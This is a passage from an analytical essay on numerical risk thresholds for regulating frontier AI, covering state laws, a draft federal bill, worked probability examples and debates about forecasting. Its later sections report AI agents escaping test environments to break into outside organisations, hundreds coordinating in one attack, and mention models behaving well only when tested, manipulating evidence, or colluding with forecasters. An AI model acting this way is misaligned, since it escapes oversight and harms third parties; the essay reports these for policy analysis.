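None of these tests includes a maximum probability. California's law and Anthropic's draft do set a threshold for harm, at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured or more than $1 billion in damage. Mother Jones' *Anthropic's AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objects that this is very high, since the government couldn't block a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. The missing probability matters at least as much. If a model had a 1% chance of enabling an attack that kills 100 people this year, judges might disagree about whether that was an imminent risk, and the wording wouldn't settle the question.

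The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 used a different adjective, barring releases that created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Later amendments brought the law closer to California's. Illinois also has a law, SB 315, on frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models). Anthropic's draft would override all three state laws, according to *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026). The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* lists rival proposals in Congress, including the FRONTIER Act, which two House members introduced in July, and a Senate draft on catastrophic risk.

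Companies mostly set limits based on what a model can do. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced in September that the company's model Astra had reached the "Critical" level for cybersecurity. With the right tools, it could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. That level does not measure how many people will try to misuse the model or how often the safeguards will stop them. Google DeepMind's framework also relies on capability levels. At the time of the Astra announcement, OpenAI had been rewriting its rules since August, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

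Anthropic's policy goes further by requiring the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. For each threat model (an account of who or what could cause a harm, and how), the report must assess the risk that remains after safeguards, but it doesn't have to express that risk as a number. The policy also recommends that the whole industry provide a "strong argument" that attackers won't become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe, but Anthropic says it can't commit to following the industry recommendations on its own. "Significantly more likely" is also a relative standard. Doubling a risk of one in 1,000 adds a thousand times as much risk as doubling a risk of one in a million.

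### Whether to set a limit

Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung made the first full case for numerical limits on AI risk in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*. Their example limits the increase, in percentage points, in the chance that cybercriminals use an AI system to cause a given amount of damage. A company that releases a model already accepts some increase of this kind, even if it hasn't calculated the size.

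A risk threshold set in advance makes it harder for a company to look at an estimate first and then decide that it is acceptable. It can also help the company spend its safety budget consistently and make sure that somebody acts on the results. Because the threshold specifies only the outcome, developers can replace a safeguard when they find a better one.

The main argument against risk thresholds is that nobody can estimate the risks reliably. A general-purpose model also has far more uses than a reactor. Setting a threshold requires weighing possible deaths against benefits and the cost of safeguards, and it gives firms a reason to produce low estimates. Koessler and her colleagues therefore recommend that companies use risk thresholds mainly to help choose capability thresholds, and rely on the capability thresholds when they make decisions. Risk estimates can also inform decisions directly,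 but shouldn't settle them.

In the chemical plant example, there are two attempts a year, a 0.05 chance of disabling the shutdown and a 0.005 chance of mass deaths after that. To keep the annual total at one in 100,000, the first two steps can have a combined probability of at most 0.02. That allows a 0.2 chance that attackers get the model's help and a 0.1 chance that they then reach the control system. If a new model raises the chance of reaching the control system to 0.4, the safeguards have to reduce the chance of getting the model's help to 0.05. The company can then make it a rule that once a model passes certain tests, it needs safeguards that fail no more than one time in 20.

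This is a sensible compromise, but the rule is only as reliable as the estimates used to set it. If the chance of disabling the shutdown is really 0.2, the rule permits four times the intended risk, and nobody who sees only the capability threshold will notice. The company should publish the calculation along with the rule.

Touzet and colleagues want risk estimates to play a larger part in deciding whether to certify an AI system. Developers would model the risks, independent experts would audit the models, and regulators would compare the results with limits set in advance. They treat a capability score as an input to a risk model, because the score leaves out who the attackers are, what they target and how the harm would happen. They also say safety cases can't replace scenario modelling, since developers don't write them to cover every path to harm.

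Most of these researchers work at SaferAI, the group behind the cyber scenarios described earlier, so they have a stake in risk modelling, but they are open about its limits. All five industries they examined (nuclear power, aviation, cybersecurity, finance and submarines) combine probabilities with fixed requirements that a system must meet whatever its calculated risk. The proposal is weakest here because developers don't fully understand the internal workings of the AI systems that training produces, so they can't yet offer equally firm guarantees. Until they can, an AI regulator would have to rely more on the estimated probability than a nuclear regulator does, with less evidence for it.

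*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* does not endorse a particular solution to this problem. It groups the difficulties by whether they come from scientific disagreement among experts, conflicts between AI practice and established risk management, or organisations' failure to do what everyone agrees they should. It also notes that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems. A company could start doing that now, without waiting for better ways to estimate probabilities.

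Policy proposals have tended to postpone this work. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) reviewed a plan for AI governance that OpenAI published in June. The plan gave much more detail on overriding state laws than on the measurement methods, threshold definitions and assessors that the rest of it depended on.

### Twelve products and the numbers they support

The table lists what the two sides would have to supply, using the same chemical plant example.

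| From | Product | Number it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Scenario register | The number of paths to the disaster, and the allowance for unlisted ones |
| Developer | Measurements tied to steps | The 0.1 chance of reaching the control system, and the lower chance without the model |
| Developer | Failure rates of safeguards in use | The 0.2 chance of getting the model's help |
| Developer | Incident and precursor logs with exposure | The two attempts a year, and the 0.4 and 0.04 a year that get further |
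| Developer | Common-cause analysis | The extra risk from one condition that makes several steps easier |
| Regulator | Event definition | The 0.005 chance that a release kills enough people to count |
| Regulator | Threshold and its unit | The limit that the total has to stay below |
| Regulator | Shared scenarios | The share of the limit that each path can use |
| Regulator | Pooled data | The step probabilities that one company has too few cases to estimate |
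| Regulator | Secure access to threat information | The number of attempts, and the 1% chance of a state attack |
| Regulator | Independent review | The chance that the analysis is wrong |
| Regulator | Rules for updating | The period for which the other numbers hold |

Some of this resembles documents that developers already write. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template from a non-profit that tests AI models, has sections on the effectiveness of safeguards, monitoring after release and outside assessors. A claim of one in 100,000 also requires connecting each document to a number.

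### From the developer

A scenario register should include the scenarios that the analysts rejected, with the date and reasons for each rejection. Comparing later incidents with the register then gives some evidence of how complete it is. If three of the next ten incidents match nothing in it, the analysts are probably missing many other scenarios and should increase their allowance for unlisted ones.

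Each test has to resemble the step whose probability it is meant to estimate. To estimate the chance of criminals reaching a control system, the company could ask teams of testers to try to reach one in a realistic replica, half with the model's help and half without. Suppose two of the 20 teams with the model succeed. The best estimate is 0.1, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.012 to 0.32. If the other numbers are right, the yearly risk could be between one in 800,000 and one in 32,000. With 20 successes among 200 teams, the interval narrows to between 0.06 and 0.15. The company would still have to show that its testers resemble real criminals.

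Developers can easily quote a safeguard's failure rate per request when the scenario needs the chance that attackers eventually get help. A framework that the developer xAI published in August 2025 set a limit of one in 20 on how often a model could answer restricted queries. The 0.2 in the chemical plant example is the chance that a group of attackers *eventually* gets help. If the group can try 50 times, and each attempt has an independent one-in-20 chance of working, the chance that at least one works is 92%. If the same weakness decides the outcome of every attempt, the chance stays at 5%. For the group's overall chance to be 20% over 50 independent attempts, the failure rate per request would have to be about one in 225.

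Developers also need failure rates from real use, where nobody labels the harmful requests in advance. Suppose a company reviews 10,000 randomly chosen conversations that its filters allowed and finds nothing dangerous. By the rule of three, up to three in 10,000 could still be dangerous. For a service with 100 million conversations a day, that could be as many as 30,000 a day. Random checks alone can't support a low figure, so the company also has to search where misuse is most likely and record how thoroughly it looked.

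An incident log is much more useful if it includes exposure, such as the number of users, conversations or hours that AI agents ran. Outsiders can use such a log to test the early part of a forecast. In the example, the company expects attackers to get the model's help 0.4 times a year. If its log shows four cases in one year, the forecast is almost certainly wrong, because if it were right, a year with four or more cases would occur only about once in 1,300 years.

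To account for common causes, a company could start with a simple grid that lists the conditions that worry it, such as a stolen model, a state attacker or misleading tests, and marks every step each one affects. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes several layers of protection from training to release, including isolated test environments, alignment tests, monitoring and blocking. A reader can't tell from a list of layers how many would fail together. For example, if a model behaves well whenever it detects a test, the alignment tests will be misleading, and staff who trust the results may also monitor the model less closely. Anthropic recognises a version of this problem in its policy, which recommends that once AI systems do much of the research behind a risk assessment, analysts consider whether those systems have manipulated the evidence.

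### From the regulator

The definition of the event can change the estimated risk more than years of research into the scenario's steps. The company's analysts counted only releases that kill more than 1,000 people, while California's threshold is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. If a release has a 0.1 chance of crossing that lower threshold, the yearly risk in the same scenario is one in 5,000.

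Regulators also have to decide what the limit covers. If the yearly risk to society from all frontier models together can be at most one in 100,000, and ten developers each have 30 equally likely scenarios, each scenario can have a yearly probability of at most about one in 30 million, which is far too small for the available methods to support. A regulator could instead set two limits, as in British nuclear power, where a yearly risk of death to a member of the public is "unacceptable" above one in 10,000 and "broadly acceptable" below one in a million. Because these limits differ by a factor of 100, an analysis that is accurate only to within a factor of ten can still distinguish a clearly unacceptable risk from a broadly acceptable one.

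If every developer has to analyse the same scenarios, regulators can compare their estimates. If one company estimates that attackers have a 0.01 chance of reaching a control system and another estimates 0.2 for a similar model, a regulator can ask both for their evidence. Each company should still add its own scenarios, because companies that rely only on a standard list could all overlook the same path.

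Pooling data helps most with the steps that developers rarely observe. If ten companies each have 600 trials of similar safeguards without a failure, their combined data can support an upper bound on the failure rate of about one in 2,000, compared with one in 200 for each company alone. But pooling can also hide one company's weak safeguards. If nine companies' safeguards never fail and the tenth's fail 1% of the time, the average failure rate is one in 1,000, a tenth of the rate that the tenth company's customers face. The regulator should publish the pooled rate only after checking that the safeguards fail at similar rates.

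No AI company can know how many foreign cyber units are planning attacks. Governments have better information, and could give developers a range to use without revealing how they know. For example, a regulator might tell every company to assume a 0.5% to 2% chance each year that a state attacks a chemical plant. This would at least prevent a developer from choosing one in 12,500 just to support its claim.

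Existing proposals differ most on independent review. Anthropic's policy requires an outside review only if a report covers a highly capable model and leaves out important information, or if the company's oversight trust asks for one. The Advanced AI Framework (Anthropic, 2026), published in June, would have governments require regular independent evaluation. It suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random, so that companies can't choose a lenient one.

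Under Anthropic's draft AI safety bill, evaluators would register with the Commerce Department, and the companies they assess could pay them as long as the payment didn't depend on the result (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Evaluators could also certify their own qualifications. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI expects such evaluators to compete by offering the least demanding audits at the lowest price. If he is right, a clean review would be only weak evidence that an analysis has no serious mistakes.

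Hashim says the draft also gives the Commerce Department no power to set standards for evaluators or for what counts as a safe model. *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*, by thezvi, quotes Bullock as saying that rulemaking is "very strong" in the FRONTIER Act and almost absent from Anthropic's draft. Bullock adds that someone who distrusts the government might reasonably want to limit its discretion. But limiting discretion has a serious drawback for risk estimates, because a definition or a limit written in 2026 would stay in force until Congress changed it, however much the evidence improved.

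### Five break-ins and no denominator

In 2026, AI agents, which carry out tasks without constant supervision, took a series of unauthorised actions that regulators could treat as precursors. In July, agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration…* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack.

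Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported a fourth hacking incident at Anthropic in September. Including the one at Hugging Face, that makes five known break-ins by the two companies' models. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* notes that none of the year's incidents caused catastrophic casualties or destruction worth billions of dollars.

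In each break-in, an AI system got out of its test environment and into someone else's computers. A catastrophe would require several more steps, such as keeping that access, gaining control of something dangerous and avoiding shutdown. As with nuclear precursors, analysts could estimate the chance of each break-in leading to a catastrophe. If there are five break-ins a year, and the risk of catastrophe from them is to stay below one in 100,000 a year, the average chance per break-in must be below one in 500,000. That may be true of these five, since the agents were far from controlling anything like a power grid, but nobody has published an analysis that would support such a figure.

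To predict how many break-ins will happen next year, we also need to know how many times an agent could have broken in. Five break-ins in 1,000 comparable tests is a rate of one in 200, while five in ten million is one in two million. The count should separate tests from ordinary use, because an agent told to hack something in a test is more likely to break into the wrong target. It should also record which model the developers were testing, what access the model had and which safeguards were on. Without these figures, we couldn't tell whether break-ins fell because the agents had become safer or only because the developers had run fewer tests.

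The 700 agents that attacked Hugging Face were in contact with one another, so the attack is closer to one event than to 700 independent ones. The share of agents that joined, 58%, helps estimate how likely other agents are to take part once an attack has begun. An analyst who assumed that agents act independently would have put the chance of 700 joining far too low.

The log is probably incomplete as well. The attack on Hugging Face took place between 11 and 13 July, but OpenAI did not conclude that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack. Anthropic's earliest breach was about three months old when the company announced it. If developers notice only half of all break-ins, the true number for the year is ten. One way to estimate the detection rate is to stage harmless break-ins without warning the monitoring staff and count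 how many they catch.

Reporting rules don't always cover events like these. Anthropic's Advanced AI Framework defines loss of control as a critical incident only if it causes death or injury, and deception of the developer only if it materially increases catastrophic risk. A break-in that hurts nobody might go unreported. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, complains that the Hugging Face attack wouldn't have reached the draft bill's threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion. That is a good objection to using the threshold for reports, but the same post quotes Anthropic's head of federal affairs saying that the draft requires companies to report when a model breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Even if regulators want a high threshold for stopping a model, they need a much lower one for collecting data.

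### The same contractor for everyone

Anthropic's first three breaches all happened in misconfigured tests. If one underlying mistake caused all three, we can learn less from them about how often such mistakes occur than we could from three separate mistakes, but more about how far a single mistake can spread.

The same applies across companies. Developers often use outside evaluators to build or run their tests, and some evaluators, including METR, have worked with more than one developer. Suppose five developers each have a 1% chance a year of a test setup that lets agents out. If these chances are independent, the probability that this happens to at least three of them in the same year is about one in 100,000. If all five rely on one contractor, and the 1% is the chance that it makes a mistake affecting every client, the probability is 1%, about a thousand times higher.

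A shared contractor can still be a good choice, because it may be more skilled than the companies' own staff and can pass on lessons from one client to the rest. But the regulator should know which tests depend on it. If the contractor also measures what the models can do, one faulty test could make every developer's risk estimate too low. Using a second contractor for some of the tests would show whether the results depend on who runs them.

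### Faster models and attackers who adapt

Only part of the analysis has to be redone when a developer releases a new model. How gas spreads over a town and how often a plant's relief valve sticks stay the same, so most of the new work is on what the model can do and how well its safeguards hold. This reduces the force of a common objection, that AI changes too quickly for the analysis to stay valid. Thirty scenarios could take one person six to twelve years, and a developer may release several models in a year. SaferAI's method of asking experts about a range of capabilities in advance would save more time.

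Rules for updating should list the changes that make a claim expire. These might include a test score above the range the experts considered, a new tool that connects the model to the outside world, or an incident that matches no scenario. Anthropic's policy, for example, requires the company to publish a new analysis within 30 days if it finds that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds than it has analysed publicly. But if the new model's yearly risk is one in 1,000, the risk in those 30 days is about one in 12,000, roughly eight times a claimed risk of one in 100,000 for the whole year. A stricter rule would require the new analysis before anyone uses the model.

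Adversaries pose a harder problem because they respond to safeguards. Suppose a company halves the chance that attackers get help from its model, from 20% to 10%. If everyone who fails then turns to another developer's model, which helps them 15% of the time, their overall chance of getting help falls from 32% to 23.5%, a drop of about 27% rather than 50%. The company can't see this switching in its own data, so regulators have good reason to maintain shared scenarios and pool reports.

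Analysts can allow for attackers adapting by assuming they will find the easiest path, instead of spreading their attempts across all paths as they did last year. This gives a higher estimate, though it still covers only paths that someone has thought of. Accident records can't show how often people will attack deliberately, because that depends on decisions they haven't made yet. A claim of one in 100,000 is most credible when it would hold even if a determined attacker tried every year.

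### Secret threats and convenient numbers

Some details of a scenario would help an attacker, so a public register can't contain everything. Developers could publish the event, the outline of the steps, and the range for the total, while reviewers with security clearance see the rest. Anthropic's framework sets a good standard for the public version, which is that a reader should be able to follow most of the reasoning and reach a similar conclusion about the level of risk. Anthropic also promises to disclose where it has removed material and to let outside reviewers comment on whether the removals were reasonable.

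Secrecy still weakens the claim for everyone except the reviewers. The most sensitive numbers, such as the chance that attackers can disable a shutdown system, are often the ones that make the overall probability small. A member of the public who can't check them has to trust the reviewers, and should allow for a larger chance that the analysis is wrong. Publishing the reviewers' disagreements, without the details behind them, would help people judge how much larger that chance should be.

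The incentive to report low numbers may be the most serious objection, because it doesn't require anyone to lie. If a company's analysts choose a value 30% below their best estimate for each of the four steps in the chemical plant example, the combined estimate falls by 76%, and none of their choices would look unreasonable. A regulator could reduce the temptation by setting default values from pooled data and asking for evidence whenever a company wants to use a lower one.

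Companies would be more careful if they had to predict things that regulators could soon check. Along with its total estimate, a developer could state how many precursors of each kind it expects in the next six months. If it repeatedly sees more than it predicted, the regulator can raise the estimate or withdraw approval. But companies would then have a reason not to notice precursors. In the year's five known break-ins, a company that searched its old test records carefully would have looked worse than one that never checked. Regulators should therefore penalise failures to search and report more heavily than the incidents themselves. They should also compare companies only after allowing for how much each one tests and how many staged break-ins its staff detect.

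## Checking a claimed figure and reporting what the evidence supports

Suppose a regulator receives a safety report that puts the chance of a disaster at one in 100,000. The regulator's reviewer rarely has time to repeat the whole analysis, but can usually find its weakest part by asking eight questions.

1. What exactly is the event, and is the figure per year, per use or per system?
2. What data support the figure, and how much exposure do they cover?
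3. If experts supplied any of the numbers, who were they and how did the company ask them?
4. What steps lead to the harm, and what evidence is there for the probability of each?
5. What could make several steps easier, or several safeguards fail, at the same time?
6. Which ways of causing the harm are missing?
7. How likely is a serious mistake in the analysis, and how high would the risk be then?
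8. Who checked the work, and were they free to report bad news?

In *Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts*, Abaluck (2026) wants forecasters to write each claim as precisely as a contract on a betting market. They must state the outcome, deadline, population, conditions and what part the AI must play. In his example, an incident that kills at least a million people counts only if access to the model was a necessary or substantial cause. Without such a rule, a company and its critics could agree that a disaster had happened and still dispute whether the forecast covered it.

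### An AI agent at 20 waterworks

Imagine a company that wants its AI agent to control how much chemical goes into the drinking water at 20 treatment plants. At each plant, a mechanical valve limits the flow whatever the agent orders, and staff watch the readings. The company expects the agent to order a dangerous dose once a year. It estimates that the valve fails to stop such a dose one time in 10,000, and that staff then miss it one time in ten. Multiplying these gives one mass poisoning in 100,000 years.

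The reviewer first asks what "mass poisoning" means. The company decides it means any case where a dose ordered by the agent puts more than 100 people in hospital, and confirms that the figure is per year for all 20 plants together. The figure excludes deliberate attacks, so the reviewer's conclusion must exclude them too.

The data come from a one-year trial at the same plants, during which staff approved every dose and nobody was harmed. By the rule of three, one year without a poisoning supports an upper bound of only about three poisonings a year. The records for the separate steps are more useful. The agent ordered one dangerous dose during the trial, and water companies had tested valves of this type 30,000 times in service without finding one stuck. The figure for the staff has much weaker support, because it is the median answer of six of the company's own engineers, and nobody ran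 a drill.

The steps make sense. Seeing one dangerous order in a year is consistent with a true average of up to 5.6 a year, at 97.5% confidence. At the same confidence, 30,000 tests without a failure are consistent with the valve failing up to once in 8,100 times. Each bound has at most a 2.5% chance of being wrong, so the reviewer can use both together with 95% confidence.

The fifth question reveals that the staff's screen and the agent use the same sensor. If that sensor fails, the agent may order a dangerous dose while the screen shows a normal reading. The reviewer therefore does not count the staff as a safeguard, which leaves a bound of 5.6 divided by 8,100, or about one in 1,500 a year.

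The company has also overlooked the hours when engineers remove a valve for repair. It agrees to switch the agent off during those hours, and this becomes a condition of the claim.

The reviewer must also account for the chance that the analysis is wrong, and starts with a 10% chance of a serious flaw. An outside firm that would catch four in five such flaws has found none, which reduces the chance to 2.2%. The reviewer guesses that the risk would be one in 100 a year if there were a flaw. This adds about one in 4,500 to the annual risk, bringing the total to one in 1,100. The reviewer can trust the firm because it saw the raw data and the company had no control over its report. Without that trust, the total would have been about one in 600.

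So the evidence supports "below one in 1,000 a year". The true risk may well be one in 100,000 or lower, but the company hasn't established that. The reviewer didn't count on the staff to notice an overdose because nobody had shown that they would, though they might.

### Bounds, ranges and comparisons

An upper bound should come with its confidence level and a note of which parts are judgement. For the waterworks, the 95% confidence level applies to the figures for the dangerous orders and the valve. The 2.2% and the one in 100 are the reviewer's judgements, and more valve testing would not make them more accurate.

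People often write "less than" without meaning a bound of this kind. Harford (2026) reports in *The problem with P(doom)* that AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. These figures have no confidence level attached, so they are probably best read as rounded central estimates, which could easily be too low.

The reviewer could instead report a range, saying that the waterworks risk probably lies between one in 100,000 and one in 1,000. The report should make clear that evidence supports the upper end, while the lower end is only the company's own estimate. The uncertainty may not matter if a regulator's limit falls outside such a range. Here the limit is at the lower end, so the range can't show that the company has met it.

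A comparison with a baseline may be easier to support than either. Existing dosing equipment also fails. If its chance of causing a mass poisoning at these 20 plants is one in 2,000 a year, the useful question is whether the agent would do better or worse. Researchers could run both systems side by side in a trial and count the dangerous orders from each.

The change in each risk's estimate is more informative than the number of risks above a threshold. According to TechTarget's *MIT study warns of major AI risk. Is governance keeping up?*, five of the 18 risks that the Delphi experts had put at 10% or more, including inequality and unemployment, stayed above 10% with better mitigation. The fall from 18 to five doesn't show how much each estimate changed, because a risk that drops from 10.1% to 9.9% leaves the list just as one that drops to zero does.

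### Belief and plausibility

All of these formats still use probability. In *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, Lohn (2026) argues that a single probability hides the difference between randomness and ignorance. He imagines a six-sided die of which you have seen only three sides, one with a star and two blank.

Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, and only one of them has a star. Based on those three sides, the probability of rolling a star is 1/3. But you know of only one star among all six sides, so the evidence *for* a star amounts to 1/6, which Lohn calls belief. Two sides have no star, so the probability can be at most 4/6, which he calls plausibility. The gap between 1/6 and 4/6 is due to the three sides you haven't seen.

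For a catastrophe, an expert divides 100% among certainty that it will happen (*C*), certainty that it won't (*N*) and ignorance (*I*). Then

belief = *C*, plausibility = *C* + *I*, probability = *C*/(*C* + *N*)

Two experts can therefore give the same probability and mean very different things by it.

| Expert | *C* | *N* | *I* | Probability | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has thorough evidence | 0.00001 | 0.99999 | 0 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.001% |
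| Knows a tenth of what matters | 0.000001 | 0.099999 | 0.9 | 1 in 100,000 | 90% |

A regulator who hears only "one in 100,000" can't tell these experts apart. Lohn recommends that policymakers keep asking for probabilities, but also ask how strong the evidence is that the event will happen and how strong the evidence is that it won't. The second question matters more when the claimed risk is very low, because a developer can easily confuse a lack of evidence of danger with evidence of safety.

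The method has serious drawbacks, several of which Lohn acknowledges. One is that rival rules for combining experts' beliefs can give very different results. Suppose two independent experts are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. If each is ignorant about the rest, their combined belief is 32% and the plausibility is 100%. If each instead assigns the rest to no catastrophe, Dempster's rule gives 4.2% for both belief and plausibility. Yager's rule, which treats conflict between experts as ignorance, gives a belief of 3% and a plausibility of 32%.

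Dempster's rule can give absurd results. In an example from the computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure that it is concussion, while each gives a brain tumour a 1% chance. Combining their opinions with Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, because it is the only diagnosis that both doctors consider possible.

The method's two extra questions seem more useful than its arithmetic. Experts have less practice with belief and plausibility than with probability, and they are still putting numbers on things they don't know. The method also doesn't tell a regulator what to do. A regulator who acted on plausibility alone would have to refuse almost every new technology, while one who acted on belief alone would approve almost anything that hadn't yet gone wrong.

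### Whether such estimates belong in policy

Some critics would keep estimates of AI risk out of policy altogether. Axios reports that Elon Musk has put the chance of doom at around 20% and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has put the chance of a catastrophic outcome at 10 to 25%. The superforecasters' median for extinction by 2100 was 0.38%. The Oxford philosopher Carissa Véliz told The Irish Times (*If AI has a '10% chance' of killing us all by 2030*, 2026) that predictions "are all over the place because we are clueless", although she suspects that the superforecasters are closer.

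In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster can try to convince a sceptic with past cases, a theory or personal judgement, but that none of these works for extinction caused by AI.

Car insurers can estimate risk from past cases, and choosing a different set of drivers might change the estimate by 20%. Extinction by AI has no comparable set of cases. For asteroids, theory can support an estimate because scientists have recorded thousands of small impacts and can use physics to extrapolate to large ones. Similar attempts for AI have started from guesses about how much computation the human brain performs, and even a correct guess wouldn't tell us whether people would lose control of the AI.

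That leaves only personal judgement. Narayanan and Kapoor read the forecasters' explanations from the 2022 existential risk tournament and found mostly the kind of speculation anyone might offer, with no quantitative models behind it.

A good track record isn't enough to support such judgements. In the original calculation, one forecaster always knows the true probability and a second is just as good but never goes below 1%. A 95% chance that the first scores better would require on the order of 100 million forecasts under the logarithmic rule and a trillion under the Brier rule. Those numbers are so large partly because the two forecasters answer different questions. If they answered the same ones, as in a tournament, most of the luck would cancel out and roughly 100,000 questions would be enough under either rule. That is still far more than in any tournament so far, so the original conclusion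 holds.

Narayanan and Kapoor argue against people who cite high probabilities to restrict AI. They think several biases push these estimates up, partly because people who worry about AI are more likely to take up forecasting it, and they put the burden of proof on whoever wants the restrictions. But their reasons apply equally to a developer who cites one in 100,000 to justify going ahead, since the developer is also using an unverifiable number to support a decision that affects other people. Narayanan and Kapoor want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and one reader of their essay made a related point by asking whether those policies shouldn't also help if the risk is high.

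They reposted the essay in October 2026 as *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, and argued in a preface that the newer estimates are no more rigorous. They don't object to forecasting in general. Narayanan advises the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel, and they accept that forecasts of nearer milestones, such as AI's economic effects, can be useful.

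Hickman, who worked for the forecasting site Metaculus, replied to the original essay in *a case for nuanced risk assessment*, arguing that everyone who takes a position on AI policy already has some estimate of the risk in mind. When Narayanan and Kapoor write that restricting AI would probably increase the risk, Hickman asks by how much.

A decision can imply a limit on the probability of a disaster. Suppose a system brings benefits worth $10 million a year and the disaster would cost $10 billion. A regulator who compares expected costs with benefits and approves the system is acting as if the yearly risk is below one in 1,000. The regulator only needs to know which side of one in 1,000 the risk is on, so a well-supported bound can be enough without a precise figure. This reasoning fails for extinction if people count the loss as practically infinite, because then even the tiniest probability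 would justify any restriction. Narayanan and Kapoor rightly object to that.

Hickman also replies that people can see disagreements in numbers that they would miss in words such as "negligible". In one example, a sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and the chance of an AI-enabled cyberattack shutting down the American power grid for a day at 1%. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in 1,000. These estimates are inconsistent, because 1% of one in 1,000 is one in 100,000, ten times the sceptic's total. Hickman doesn't mention the contradiction, but it supports the argument for stating numbers, since nobody could have found it if the sceptic had only said "negligible".

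You can't always tell from people's probability estimates what they disagree about. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 22-person study with worried and sceptical participants. Lohn shows that groups as far apart as these could see equally little evidence for a catastrophe, and differ simply because one sees far more evidence against it.

These replies give good reasons to write estimates down and compare them. But they don't show that any estimate is accurate, and a regulator enforcing a limit needs accurate ones.

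### Examining the pathways

In a November 2026 essay in Breakthrough Journal, longtime critics of predictions of environmental doom ask analysts to spend less time on the total probability of catastrophe and more on "the actual pathways to catastrophic outcomes" and the assumptions and mathematics behind any precise figure. They are equally sceptical of predictions of AI doom, but they accept that governments and criminals could do terrible damage with AI.

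They criticise a 2025 study by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, which looked for ways AI could cause human extinction. The study ruled out nuclear war because there aren't enough warheads to kill everyone, though hundreds of millions of people or more could die. But it considered extinction plausible if AI secretly produced huge quantities of powerful greenhouse gases. They ask why an AI that could secretly take over so much industry couldn't also build more warheads. A reviewer can find possible inconsistencies like this by comparing the assumptions behind two scenarios, whatever their probabilities.

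A pathway can also be useful without a probability. In Harvard Gazette's *Is it already too late to reduce catastrophic AI risk?* (2026), computer scientist Stephen Casper describes a "pre-mortem" in which he and his colleagues imagined a major terrorist attack that AI had made possible and worked out how it might have happened. They expect the AI to be either a poorly protected commercial model or one that anyone can download, which is harder to safeguard. A regulator could use this expectation to decide which models to inspect first.

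Harford gives an example of the opposite failure. Planners at a large mainframe manufacturer carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power, but didn't think seriously about whether it would be met by mainframes or by laptops and game consoles, so even a perfect forecast wouldn't have helped them much.

But examining pathways doesn't remove the need for probabilities when the law sets a numerical limit. The Breakthrough essay also claims that new risks usually turn out to resemble old ones, which is itself a judgement about how likely unfamiliar pathways are.

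### Forecasts that trigger regulation

Abaluck proposes giving forecasts a much larger role. A public agency, or a contractor working for one, would run several AI forecasting systems with read-only access to every leading developer's code, training runs and research notes. Each system would estimate the chance of specific disasters over the next one, three, six and twelve months if the developer carried on as planned. If the estimates rose above a set level, the developer would have to pause. It could resume once the forecast risk of resuming had fallen and stayed down for a fixed period.

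Abaluck's proposal is attractive because regulators wouldn't have to wait until a model had shown a dangerous ability. He wants the agency to test the forecasters first on more frequent events, such as release dates, benchmark results and minor security failures. He also proposes using different forecasting systems and hiding their identity from developers, so that the AI systems under review can't easily collude with them. Developers that hid information could face penalties, including losing permission to train models.

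In June 2026 Abaluck found that the best AI models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and still behind superforecasters. By November, according to the blog post *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, specialised AI forecasters equalled or beat top human performance on ordinary questions. But Abaluck's proposal depends on conditional questions, which are about what will happen *if* something else does. AI forecasters did significantly worse on these when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and experts the blogger consulted thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on such questions.

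The proposal also leaves open the level of risk at which a pause should begin. Abaluck says only that a risk of extinction above 10% within a year would require immediate action. A trigger at one in 100,000 would be much harder to operate. If the true risk stayed at one in 200,000, but forecasts varied so much that one forecast in 20 was more than three times too high, about one forecast in seven would still cross the limit. It would be safer to base the trigger on precursors that happen often enough for the agency to check the forecasts, and to treat the estimate for the disaster itself as a reason to look more closely.

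### When the evidence falls short of the limit

Suppose the legal limit for the waterworks is one in 100,000 a year and the reviewer's bound is one in 1,000. The regulator can refuse permission, but that would leave the existing dosing equipment and its risks in place. The regulator also has several other choices.

The regulator should require the evidence that could change the result most. Giving the staff their own sensor and running surprise drills would help more than further valve tests. If the staff missed no more than one overdose in ten, the total probability would fall to about one in 3,500. Valve tests alone wouldn't be enough, because the possible flaw in the analysis contributes one in 4,500 even if the valve never fails.

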